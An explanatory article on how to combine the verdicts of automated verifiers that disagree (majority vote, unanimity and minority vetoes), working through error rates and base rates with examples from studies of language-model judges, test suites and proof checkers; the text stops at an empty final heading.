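# How to combine the verdicts of automated verifiers that disagree

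## What verifiers decide and how they go wrong

A verifier is an automated check that returns a verdict on whether to accept an output, such as a program, a proof or an answer to a question. Developers of AI systems use verifiers to pick one answer out of many attempts, to decide which answers to reward in training, and to stop bad work before anyone relies on it. Every verifier makes some mistakes, so developers often run several on the same output. This group of verifiers, called a verifier stack, needs a rule for combining verdicts because its members will sometimes disagree and the system must still take a single action on the output.

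### Sixteen verdicts on one proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six hard problems that require written proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that NVIDIA entered in 2026. For each problem, the system first drafts 384 proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Two differently trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra language model then each grade every draft eight times, without a reference solution. A grade of 1 means complete and correct, 0.5 means minor errors or omissions, and 0 means a fatal flaw. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 grades are 1. If no proof passes, it rewrites the best drafts using the criticisms and grades them again, for at most eight rounds. It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

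Human graders could not have done this job during the contest, because each session lasts four and a half hours and the opening round alone produces more than a thousand drafts per session. Other work is too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's Claude model and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Shorter AI proofs can also be hard to check. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which reports expert reviews of such proofs, one reviewer rated a proof essentially flawless but still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line."

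### The kinds of verifier and their usual errors

Verifiers differ in what they compare an output with, which affects the mistakes they make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the verifiers that supply rewards for training language models, and these studies show a rough pattern.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It usually errs by accepting bad code, since a program can fail on inputs that no test covers. HumanEval is a commonly used set of programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, the measured success rates of models dropped by up to 28.9%.

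Rule checks use fixed rules to compare a final answer with a reference answer, and they tend to err by rejecting correct answers. A check that matches text may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference only in language, format or notation.

Language-model judges read the output and grade it as a person might. They can handle unfamiliar wording but are biased towards accepting. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based check in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

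Reward models are language models trained to score the quality of an answer, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The threshold largely determines whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones is the more common error. One reward model in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to certainty, but only about whether a proof supports the formal statement in the file. They don't check whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind. In 2026 Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and Lean accepted the proof. Anthropic notes in its documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that no human mathematician had checked the proof and that Lean does not establish that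 the encoded statements capture everything in the paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community and that of Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the statement as well as the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. In one group of tests that language models wrote for code repairs, 61.9% wrongly rejected the known correct repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. Anyone combining verifiers should therefore measure each one on the kind of work it will check.

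### Two errors, a base rate and a worked example

A false accept is a bad output that a verifier, or a whole stack of verifiers, accepts. A false reject is a good output that the verifier or stack rejects. The false-accept rate is the share of bad outputs accepted, and the false-reject rate is the share of good outputs rejected. The base rate is the share of outputs that are bad before any checking.

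For example, a single verifier might check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad (a 10% base rate), with a false-reject rate of 5% and a false-accept rate of 30%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad outputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 outputs that the verifier accepts, 30 (3.4%) are bad. The verifier accepts nearly a third of all bad outputs, but this percentage is low mainly because most of the outputs were good to begin with.

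The figures of 30% and 3.4% measure different things, and the literature does not name them consistently. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) defines its "false-acceptance rate" as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which would be 3.4% here. Gupta and Joshi call accepting a wrong answer a false positive, whereas *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) calls accepting a flawed proof a false negative. Readers who compare published rates therefore have to check how each paper defines them.

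The link between the two figures runs through the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *a* for the false-accept rate and *r* for the false-reject rate. Then

share of accepted outputs that are bad = *ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

With *b* = 0.1, *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, this gives 0.03 / 0.885, or 3.4% again. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works through a harsher case, in which only 1% of the proposed conclusions are correct. If a verifier accepts 90% of the correct conclusions and 1% of the incorrect ones, only 47.6% of the conclusions it accepts are correct.

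Base rates that bad, or nearly that bad, do occur on hard problems. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on 700 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 137 of the 200 answers evaluators could clearly judge were wrong, even though Aletheia has a built-in checker. If 68.5% of the work given to the verifier from the table were bad, as in that sample, and its two error rates stayed the same, about 41% of what it accepted would be bad, instead of 3.4%.

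### From several verdicts to one action

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to count them. A *k*-of-*n* rule accepts an output if at least *k* of *n* verifiers accept it. Majority vote sets *k* just above half of *n*. Unanimity sets *k* equal to *n*, which is the same as an any-veto rule because one objection is enough to reject. Minority vetoes fall between these two and reject once a set number of verifiers, fewer than half, object. Naik and colleagues used an 8-of-12 rule to check proofs, and NVIDIA's olympiad system used 16-of-16.

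Raising *k*, the number of accepting verdicts required, reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Moshkov and colleagues tried several thresholds on 300 proofs, most of them from the difficult end of the range. Requiring all 16 verdicts gave a false-accept rate of 1.1% and a false-reject rate of 81.3%. At 14 of 16, the rates were 17.0% and 59.4%; at 12 of 16, they were 25.4% and 30.9%. A jury of three other language models determined which proofs counted as correct, so these rates measure agreement with that jury and only indirectly with mathematicians.

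Besides accepting or rejecting an output, a system can escalate it to an adjudicator, either a stronger model or a human, who decides the case. For example, hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked for years without AI on a broader form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems they had spotted with the help of various AI models, and Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes those objections as still in need of clarification. Rejecting the draft because of these reports would be premature, and so would ignoring them, so someone with the right expertise has to assess them.

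### Why verifiers disagree

Some disagreement is due to chance. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may pass a proof on one run and fail it on the next. Naik and colleagues measured this by giving a model the same proof and instructions three times and counting how often all three verdicts matched. For Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, they matched on 76.8% of the proofs in one collection. Combining 12 verdicts under the 8-of-12 rule raised the figure to 92.0%. Larger models were more consistent even before their verdicts were combined.

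Verifiers also disagree because they apply different standards, and repeat runs don't remove this kind of disagreement. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 888 expert-labelled proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, treating customary omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Instructions can also change the standard a single model applies. In experiments by Naik and colleagues, a prompt that enforced strict step-by-step grading made models more likely to reject correct proofs.

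Verifiers may also see different evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers for AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. One of them, WebJudge, receives selected screenshots and the full list of the agent's actions, but not the agent's final answer. The WebVoyager evaluator receives screenshots and the final answer, but not the list of actions. A false claim in the final answer can therefore mislead the WebVoyager evaluator but not WebJudge. Sometimes the difference is accidental. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to a formula about the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped the bar over one symbol, which changed the symbol's meaning from failure to success. The objection was sound for the altered formula but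 not for the one in the manuscript.

Finally, two verifiers may answer different questions and both be right. Rosset and colleagues distinguish how well an agent carried out a task from whether the user got the desired result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add the item to the cart deserves full marks on the first and fails on the second. Voting between those two verdicts would make little sense, and it would be better to decide first which question matters.

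### What independent errors would mean

Most simple calculations about verifier stacks assume that verifiers make errors independently. This means that once we know whether an output is good or bad, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Verifiers with independent errors still agree often, because they all respond to the quality of the work.

The independence assumption matters because it lets us multiply error rates. Suppose two verifiers each accept 30% of bad outputs, and a stack accepts only what both accept. If their errors are independent, the stack accepts 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad outputs, so 9 of the 100 in the example get through. If both miss exactly the same flaws, all 30 get through and the second verifier adds nothing. Each verifier's error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't judge a stack of any size from those rates alone.

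Independence is most plausible where verifiers have little in common. Programmers have written versions of Lean's central checking program in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Language models are less likely to be independent, because they may share training data and habits of reading, and some flaws are hard for any reader to notice. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled examples, and describes full independence given the true answer as unlikely in practice. For example, one proof in the audit by Moshkov and colleagues rested on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three versions of the olympiad system's model graded the proof eight times each, and all 24 grades were perfect. If each grade had carried an independent 30% chance of missing the flaw, the probability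 of 24 perfect grades would have been below one in a trillion.

Four rules can turn the verifiers' verdicts into a decision: majority vote, unanimity or a minority veto, learned weighting (which gives more reliable verifiers more weight), and escalation. The choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is, whether the verifiers err on the same cases, whether disagreement is a useful warning, what happens when a system selects outputs that pass or is trained to produce them, and whether human reviewers improve the disputed decisions.

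## Majority vote: the case for averaging out individual errors

Under majority vote, one verifier's mistake does not change the combined verdict as long as most of the others judge the same output correctly. The mathematical argument for this is more than two centuries old and comes from the study of juries.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. In the modern form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1. The votes behave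 like tosses of a coin weighted towards the correct answer. With more tosses, it becomes less likely that most land on the wrong side.

Suppose five independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

Suppose five verifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The probability that their majority is right is 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94, where 10 is the number of ways to pick which three verifiers are right and 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The majority therefore errs on about 6% of outputs, compared with 20% for each verifier. A majority of three such verifiers would be right 90% of the time, and a majority of nine 98% of the time. Weaker verifiers gain less: if five are each right 60% of the time, their majority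 is right 68% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority worse.

### Why count the votes equally?

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no rule does better than a plain count if the models are equally accurate and err independently once the right answer is fixed. For example, if the 80% verifiers are equally reliable on good and bad outputs, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. Only the difference between the two counts matters. A 3–2 vote to accept therefore multiplies the odds by 4, the same as one verifier's acceptance, while a 5–0 vote multiplies them by 1,024.

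Majority vote also needs no labelled data, only the verdicts. Weighting verifiers by their reliability usually requires a calibration set of outputs whose correct labels are known. For work that people cannot easily check, these labels are hard to get or don't exist.

Majority vote also limits the damage a few broken verifiers can do. Suppose one of the five verifiers above breaks and rejects everything. Under an any-veto rule, the stack would reject every output. Under majority vote, it still accepts a good output when at least three of the four working verifiers do, which happens 82% of the time. That is down from 94%, but the stack remains usable, and the developer doesn't need to know which verifier is broken.

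All of this depends on the verifiers making independent errors. Running one model several times guarantees equal accuracy, but the runs are also likely to share the model's blind spots. Using different models may not be enough either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that errors were so correlated that a panel of nine did little or no better than its best member.

### Smaller models in place of a large one

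In 2024, developers who wanted a model to grade answers typically used GPT-4, then one of the strongest available. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) instead pooled the verdicts of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On question-answering tasks, each model used a reference answer to judge whether another system's answer was correct. The paper measured the verdicts' agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

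The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 on three datasets, against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4, and cost seven to eight times less. On a separate set of questions, a model's answers were overrated most when that model was the judge. The panel's deviations from the human scores varied less across the graded models than any single judge's did.

Voting explains only part of the panel's success. Claude 3 Haiku alone scored 0.749 on the first dataset, barely below the panel, and 0.873 on the third, above the panel. GPT-4 was also using an unsuitable prompt, and its score on the first dataset rose to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to overthink. The panel's main advantage was that it did well on all three datasets without anyone needing to know beforehand which model would be best on each. Verga and colleagues did not test the panel on mathematics or reasoning, where checking an answer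 is much harder than comparing it with a reference.

### Verifiers that look for different things

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, varied both what the verifiers look for and which model they use. They built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The verifiers checked different things, such as the mathematics, the logic or the facts. Some gave an immediate verdict, and others worked through the solution step by step. For each question, a model wrote 16 candidate answers, each verifier approved or rejected every candidate, and the system picked the candidate with the most approvals.

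A majority vote can average out individual errors. In one example, five verifiers examined a wrong solution to a competition problem. One approved it without analyzing it step by step. Another checked for mistakes in unit conversion and approved it because the problem contained no units. The other three found the error, so the majority verdict was correct.

The method raised accuracy on the MATH competition problems from 64.7% to 72.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68.3% to 76.3% for GPT-4o. Both models were stronger than the verifiers checking them. With 256 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 52.7% for a single attempt to 69%. Choosing the most common answer, or the one a trained reward model scored highest, levelled off at about 61%.

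The results were less consistent elsewhere. A reward model did better than the vote with GPT-4o on MATH (80.7%), and on HumanEval GPT-4o scored 92% with the vote but 94% with a single attempt. A mixed set of verifiers beat repeated runs of the single best verifier in seven of eight comparisons, though two of those wins were by less than one point and half the comparisons used only 100 questions.

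For the main results, the researchers also used some labelled data to choose a subset of the 20 verifiers for each subject. This selection made fairly little difference, since using all 20 lowered the results by between zero and four points in the eight comparisons they report.

These results support counting approvals equally but don't directly support a majority threshold. If only the unit-conversion verifier can spot a flaw, its objection lowers the candidate's count by one, which may be enough for another candidate to win. In a majority vote on a single output, the same objection would change the result only if the vote was close.

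### A majority can follow its middle member

Some verifiers differ mainly in how strict they are. If three verifiers rank all outputs in the same order but set different thresholds for acceptance, at least two will accept an output exactly when it meets the middle threshold. The majority vote therefore always matches the verdict of the second-strictest verifier.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, tests how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For the part that requires professional expertise, experts broke the reference answers into 5,414 short assertions. Three models then judged separately whether a product's answer contained each assertion, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers also left out each model in turn and measured how often the other two disagreed.

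| Verifier | Assertions it accepted | Ties when it was left out | Assertions on which it dissented alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 14.0% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 22.0% | about 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 11.1% | about 12% |

The last column is calculated from the ties between pairs of verifiers. GPT-5.4 disagreed with Claude on 11.1% of assertions and with Gemini on 14.0%. The sum of these rates double-counts the assertions on which GPT-5.4 was outvoted and counts those on which Claude or Gemini was outvoted once. Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other on 22.0% of assertions, which are exactly the ones where one of them was outvoted. GPT-5.4 was therefore outvoted on (11.1 + 14.0 − 22.0) / 2, or about 1.5%, of assertions.

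Shaik and colleagues conclude that the three models are not redundant, because every pair leaves at least 11% of assertions undecided. That is true of pairs, but GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict about 98.5% of the time, with roughly a third of the model calls. The panel was still useful because nobody needed to know beforehand which model would be the middle one in strictness, and picking a single model at random could have moved the acceptance rate by more than ten points. But the test measures agreement with the panel, so it can't show whether the middle model's level of strictness was right.

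### How a majority amplifies a lean

The main objection to majority vote is that it strengthens whatever tendency most verifiers share. Condorcet's theorem uses a single probability of being right, but a verifier has one for good outputs and another for bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that accounts for this. In a criminal trial, it requires each judge to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A verifier that misses most bad outputs fails this condition even if its overall accuracy is high.

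Suppose each of five independent verifiers catches only 25% of bad outputs. The chance that at least three of them catch the same one is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104.

The majority catches about 10% of bad outputs, which is less than half of what any one member catches. Nine such verifiers would catch about 5%. Now suppose that each verifier also wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, and that 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad:

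| | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 75 | 45 | 88% |
| Majority of five | 90 | 1 | 91% |

The panel is more accurate overall but lets more bad work through. A developer who tracked only accuracy would think it was an improvement. With enough verifiers of this kind, the majority would accept almost everything and still be right 90% of the time, because 90% of the outputs are good.

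The optimality proof by Ai, Pan and colleagues doesn't remove this problem. They shuffle the answer labels at random, so that each model is equally accurate whichever label is correct. Shuffling makes sense for options A and B in a multiple-choice test, but "accept" and "reject" aren't interchangeable, and verifiers can be much better at recognising one kind of output than the other.

Language-model verifiers are often lenient enough for this to matter. In proof-checking tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of invalid proofs. A majority vote of five independent verifiers with that rate would reject only about 28%. Panels can also lean toward strictness. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of seven had more strict verifiers than lenient ones, and most of its mistakes in close votes were false rejects.

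### When the lone dissenter is right

In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), majority voting reduced errors on claims with clear evidence but increased them on claims with conflicting evidence, where the models' habit of taking a side was inappropriate. In the initial test, three models judged whether the evidence supported a factual claim, refuted it, or was insufficient, with no option to report a conflict. On claims with clear evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone was right 84% of the time and the majority 95%. On 150 claims labeled in the dataset as having conflicting evidence, Haiku wrongly took a side 84.0% of the time and the majority 88.7%. The harmful effect was modest and did not appear on a second dataset.

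Xu then gave the models a "conflicting" option and instructions that strongly encouraged its use. The majority still took a side on 28 of the 150 claims. Of the 27 with complete votes, all three models took the same side on 14, so no way of counting their votes could have helped. On the other 13, two models outvoted one that had declined to take a side. One such claim was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. The evidence refuted this as a general rule but described legal complications in Northern Ireland. One model answered "conflicting", and the other two answered "refuted".

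Defenders of majority vote can reply that these cases show only the harm done by outvoting dissenters. On the same 150 claims, 24.0% of the time the majority overruled a lone model that had wrongly taken a side, and 9.3% of the time it overruled one that had rightly declined to. When Xu let a single "conflicting" vote decide the outcome, the share of conflicting claims the panel recognised rose from 77.3% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on the clear claims fell from 78% to 67%. There is also some doubt about which dissenters were right, because two reviewers labelled 20 of the claims using the same written rubric and never both marked the same claim as having a conflict worth preserving.

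The defenders' reply is strongest when verifiers are good. If five independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time, the lone dissenter in a 4–1 split is 64 times as likely to be wrong as right. When verifiers are lenient, the strength of the reply depends heavily on how many outputs are bad. For the five that each catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, a lone objection is correct only about 18% of the time when 10% of outputs are bad, so ignoring it is usually right. When 68.5% are bad, as in the sample of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, a lone objection is correct about 81% of the time, but majority vote still ignores it.

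## Unanimity and veto: the case for letting an objection reject

A majority vote overrides a lone objection, however good it is, while a veto lets one or a few objections reject an output. The case for vetoes is that a verifier that objects to a proof can usually point to a faulty step, while a verifier that approves has only failed to find one.

### Why an objection can outweigh several approvals

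A hundred-step proof fails if one step is wrong, so a verifier must check every step to properly approve it but needs to find only one bad step to reject it. Language models often approve without checking everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines verdicts on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In 89–100% of the false accepts, the verifier reran the solver's own worked examples and never checked the rule against the new grid.

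People who build such systems therefore treat a clean review as weak evidence. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google Research system for long mathematical proofs, warns that a clean record may reflect weak tests. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers the use of language models in economic theory, adds that when a verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made were unsuccessful.

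An objection can be much stronger evidence than an approval. Suppose a verifier accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones. An approval is then 0.96/0.75 = 1.28 times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the output is good by 1.28. An objection is 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 times as likely for a bad output, so it divides those odds by 6.25. If such verifiers err independently, it takes eight approvals to outweigh one objection. The output may still be more likely good than bad after an objection, because the odds also depend on the base rate.

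The calculation favours objections only because this verifier is lenient. The rule-based check on MATH-500 described earlier erred only by rejecting right answers, so a stack that includes it should accept any answer it approves but shouldn't reject an answer on its objection alone.

A second advantage of objections is that someone else can check them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a valid critique to include a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget.

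Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a good example from Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems with expert labels. One problem divides a large rectangle into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution, which the original annotators had labelled valid, includes the claim that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. One wide rectangle above two squares is a counterexample, because no three pieces share a corner and the cut between the squares stops halfway up. Anyone can confirm this without reading the rest of the proof, and no number of approvals would make the claim true.

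The same thing happens in research. Nie and colleagues' system reported a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. If each round had counted as a vote on that step, the objection would have lost by at least 12 to 1. Lin and colleagues designed their final review to prevent this. It merges duplicate criticisms but keeps distinct ones, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews approve it in general terms.

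### How a veto changes the error rates

The previous section considered five independent verifiers that each catch 25% of bad outputs and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. An any-veto rule misses a bad output only if all five miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of bad outputs. It accepts a good output only if all five accept it, so it wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of good ones. A minority veto by two of the five falls in between.

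| Rule | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 25% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two objections reject | 37% | 2% |
| One objection rejects | 76% | 23% |

The two-objection rule does better than a single verifier on both kinds of error. The any-veto rule catches far more bad work but rejects nearly a quarter of the good work.

### Fourteen verifiers and 366 student programs

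In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested minority vetoes on feedback for beginning programmers. Fourteen language models commented on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the validity of all 14 models' comments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

Most verifiers accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 verifiers, so no voting rule could have caught them.

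The researchers estimated each model's precision, the share of its comments that were valid, and judged each method by its largest error across the six labelled models. The worst single verifier was off by 17.6 percentage points. Majority vote was hardly better at 14.8 points, but most of that error came from missing verdicts.

The verifiers had to answer in a fixed format and failed to 9.7% of the time, for instance by misquoting the comment or inventing a label such as "partially valid". The majority rule accepted a comment only if at least eight of the 14 verifiers called it valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as an objection. If seven verifiers approved a comment and the other seven returned nothing usable, the rule rejected it. Since most comments were valid, most of these rejections were wrong. Repairing many of the faulty answers by matching labels, line numbers and misquoted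 text cut the missing share to 3.5% and the majority rule's largest error to 4.8 points.

A veto by four of the 14 had a largest error of 2.8 points after the repair, and missing verdicts made little difference. The veto requires four objections, so a missing verdict counts as an approval. When all 14 verdicts are present, this is the same as requiring 11 approvals, but a comment with ten approvals and four missing verdicts passes the veto and fails the 11-approval rule. Counting missing verdicts as approvals worked well here because few comments were bad, but it would be dangerous if verifiers tended to crash or run out of time on bad outputs.

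Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four objections because it best matched the human labels. The veto therefore needed a calibration set. Without labels, a developer would have had no good way to choose between three, four and six objections.

The veto is also a poor way to filter a model's comments, even though it estimates the model's precision with only a small error. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for the majority. At those rates, if 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would wrongly accept 52 and wrongly reject 42. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the estimated precision would be 93.5% against a true value of 92.5%. But 42 of the 65 comments it rejected would be valid.

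The researchers found a better method for measuring a model's precision, which corrects for the verifiers' known leniency. If the model's true precision is *g*, and a verifier accepts a share *p* of valid comments and a share *q* of invalid ones, it will accept *gp* + (1 − *g*)*q* of the model's comments. For example, if *p* is 0.96, *q* is 0.75 and the verifier accepts 94% of the comments, then *g* is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%.

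The regression estimates the precision of all 14 models and the two rates of all 14 verifiers together, using human labels to anchor the fit. It depends heavily on those labels: the error on the sixth model averaged 1.2 points when five models had labels, but the largest error was 15.8 points when none did. It also assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. Because it corrects only the overall estimate, it can't identify which comments to reject.

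### Reading a proof in smaller pieces

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, applied the any-veto rule to mathematical proofs. Their instructions told the verifier to let minor, easily fixed errors pass and to reject only for critical ones. They compared three ways of organising the reviews:

- **Simple:** the model reviews the whole proof *n* times, and one reported critical error rejects it.
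- **Vertical:** the system cuts the proof into chunks of at most *k* lines. The model reviews each chunk once, with the full proof available for context, and an error in any chunk rejects the proof.
- **Progressive:** the model first reviews the whole proof. If it finds no error, the system halves the proof and the model reviews each half, then each quarter, and so on. With *n* rounds there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 reviews, and *k* sets a minimum chunk size. The process ends after the first round that finds an error.

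The progressive version saves effort because proofs with obvious errors fail early, and only the survivors get a close reading.

The researchers first compared the simple version with majority vote on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Extra reviews barely changed majority vote's results but steadily improved the veto's. This fits the five-verifier calculation above, since a single review usually misses a subtle flaw.

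On the full 1,000 proofs, the progressive version with up to seven reviews had these effects for GPT-5-mini:

| | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One review | about 66% | 91.7% |
| Progressive | 81.6% | 85.0% |

The 66% follows from the paper's balanced score, the harmonic mean of the two columns. The gain in flawed proofs caught was more than twice the loss in correct proofs accepted. On the 300-proof subset, twelve simple reviews had a slightly higher balanced score than the progressive version (0.87 against 0.85), but they cost about 7 cents per proof instead of 1.4.

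Huang and colleagues also used the veto inside a system that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems without checking, 17 with twelve simple reviews and 22 with the progressive version. With only six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 could be partly luck.

More reviews help only if they find errors that earlier ones missed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested this on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and further reviews of the same kind added almost nothing. The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as a set of self-contained modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the modules separately. One pass found 66%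 of the errors, and repeated passes raised this to 71%. The sample is small, but the result, like those of Huang and colleagues, suggests that reading a proof more closely helps more than rereading it in the same way.

### When the verifier was right and the annotators were wrong

The drop in the last table, from 91.7% of correct proofs accepted to 85.0%, is accurate only if the human labels are right. Huang and colleagues checked the labels by reading a sample of the proofs that human graders had marked correct and the progressive version had rejected. They sorted the objections into three groups. Critical objections identified a real error or a serious gap that the graders had missed. Minor objections were about typos or easily fixed slips, and nonsense objections came from misunderstanding the proof.

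| Verifier | Objections read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejects were correct. If the sample is typical, its vetoes were wrong much less often than the benchmark suggests. But 18 of the 20 objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, were nonsense, so its false rejects were mostly real.

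There is reason for some caution, because the researchers were judging their own method and looked at only one kind of disagreement with the labels. Nie and colleagues provide some independent support. They re-examined all 200 solutions in Hard2Verify and changed five of the 42 "valid" labels to "invalid", and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five solutions relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

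Both results matter for work that people can't easily check. As the work gets harder, a verifier's objection will more often point to something that a human reader missed, and a human label will be less reliable for deciding whether the objection is correct. But the table also shows how much the any-veto rule depends on the panel's weakest verifier. With one Qwen3-30B-A3B on a panel of strong verifiers, the rule would still reject good proofs for nonsense reasons.

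### Checking the objections

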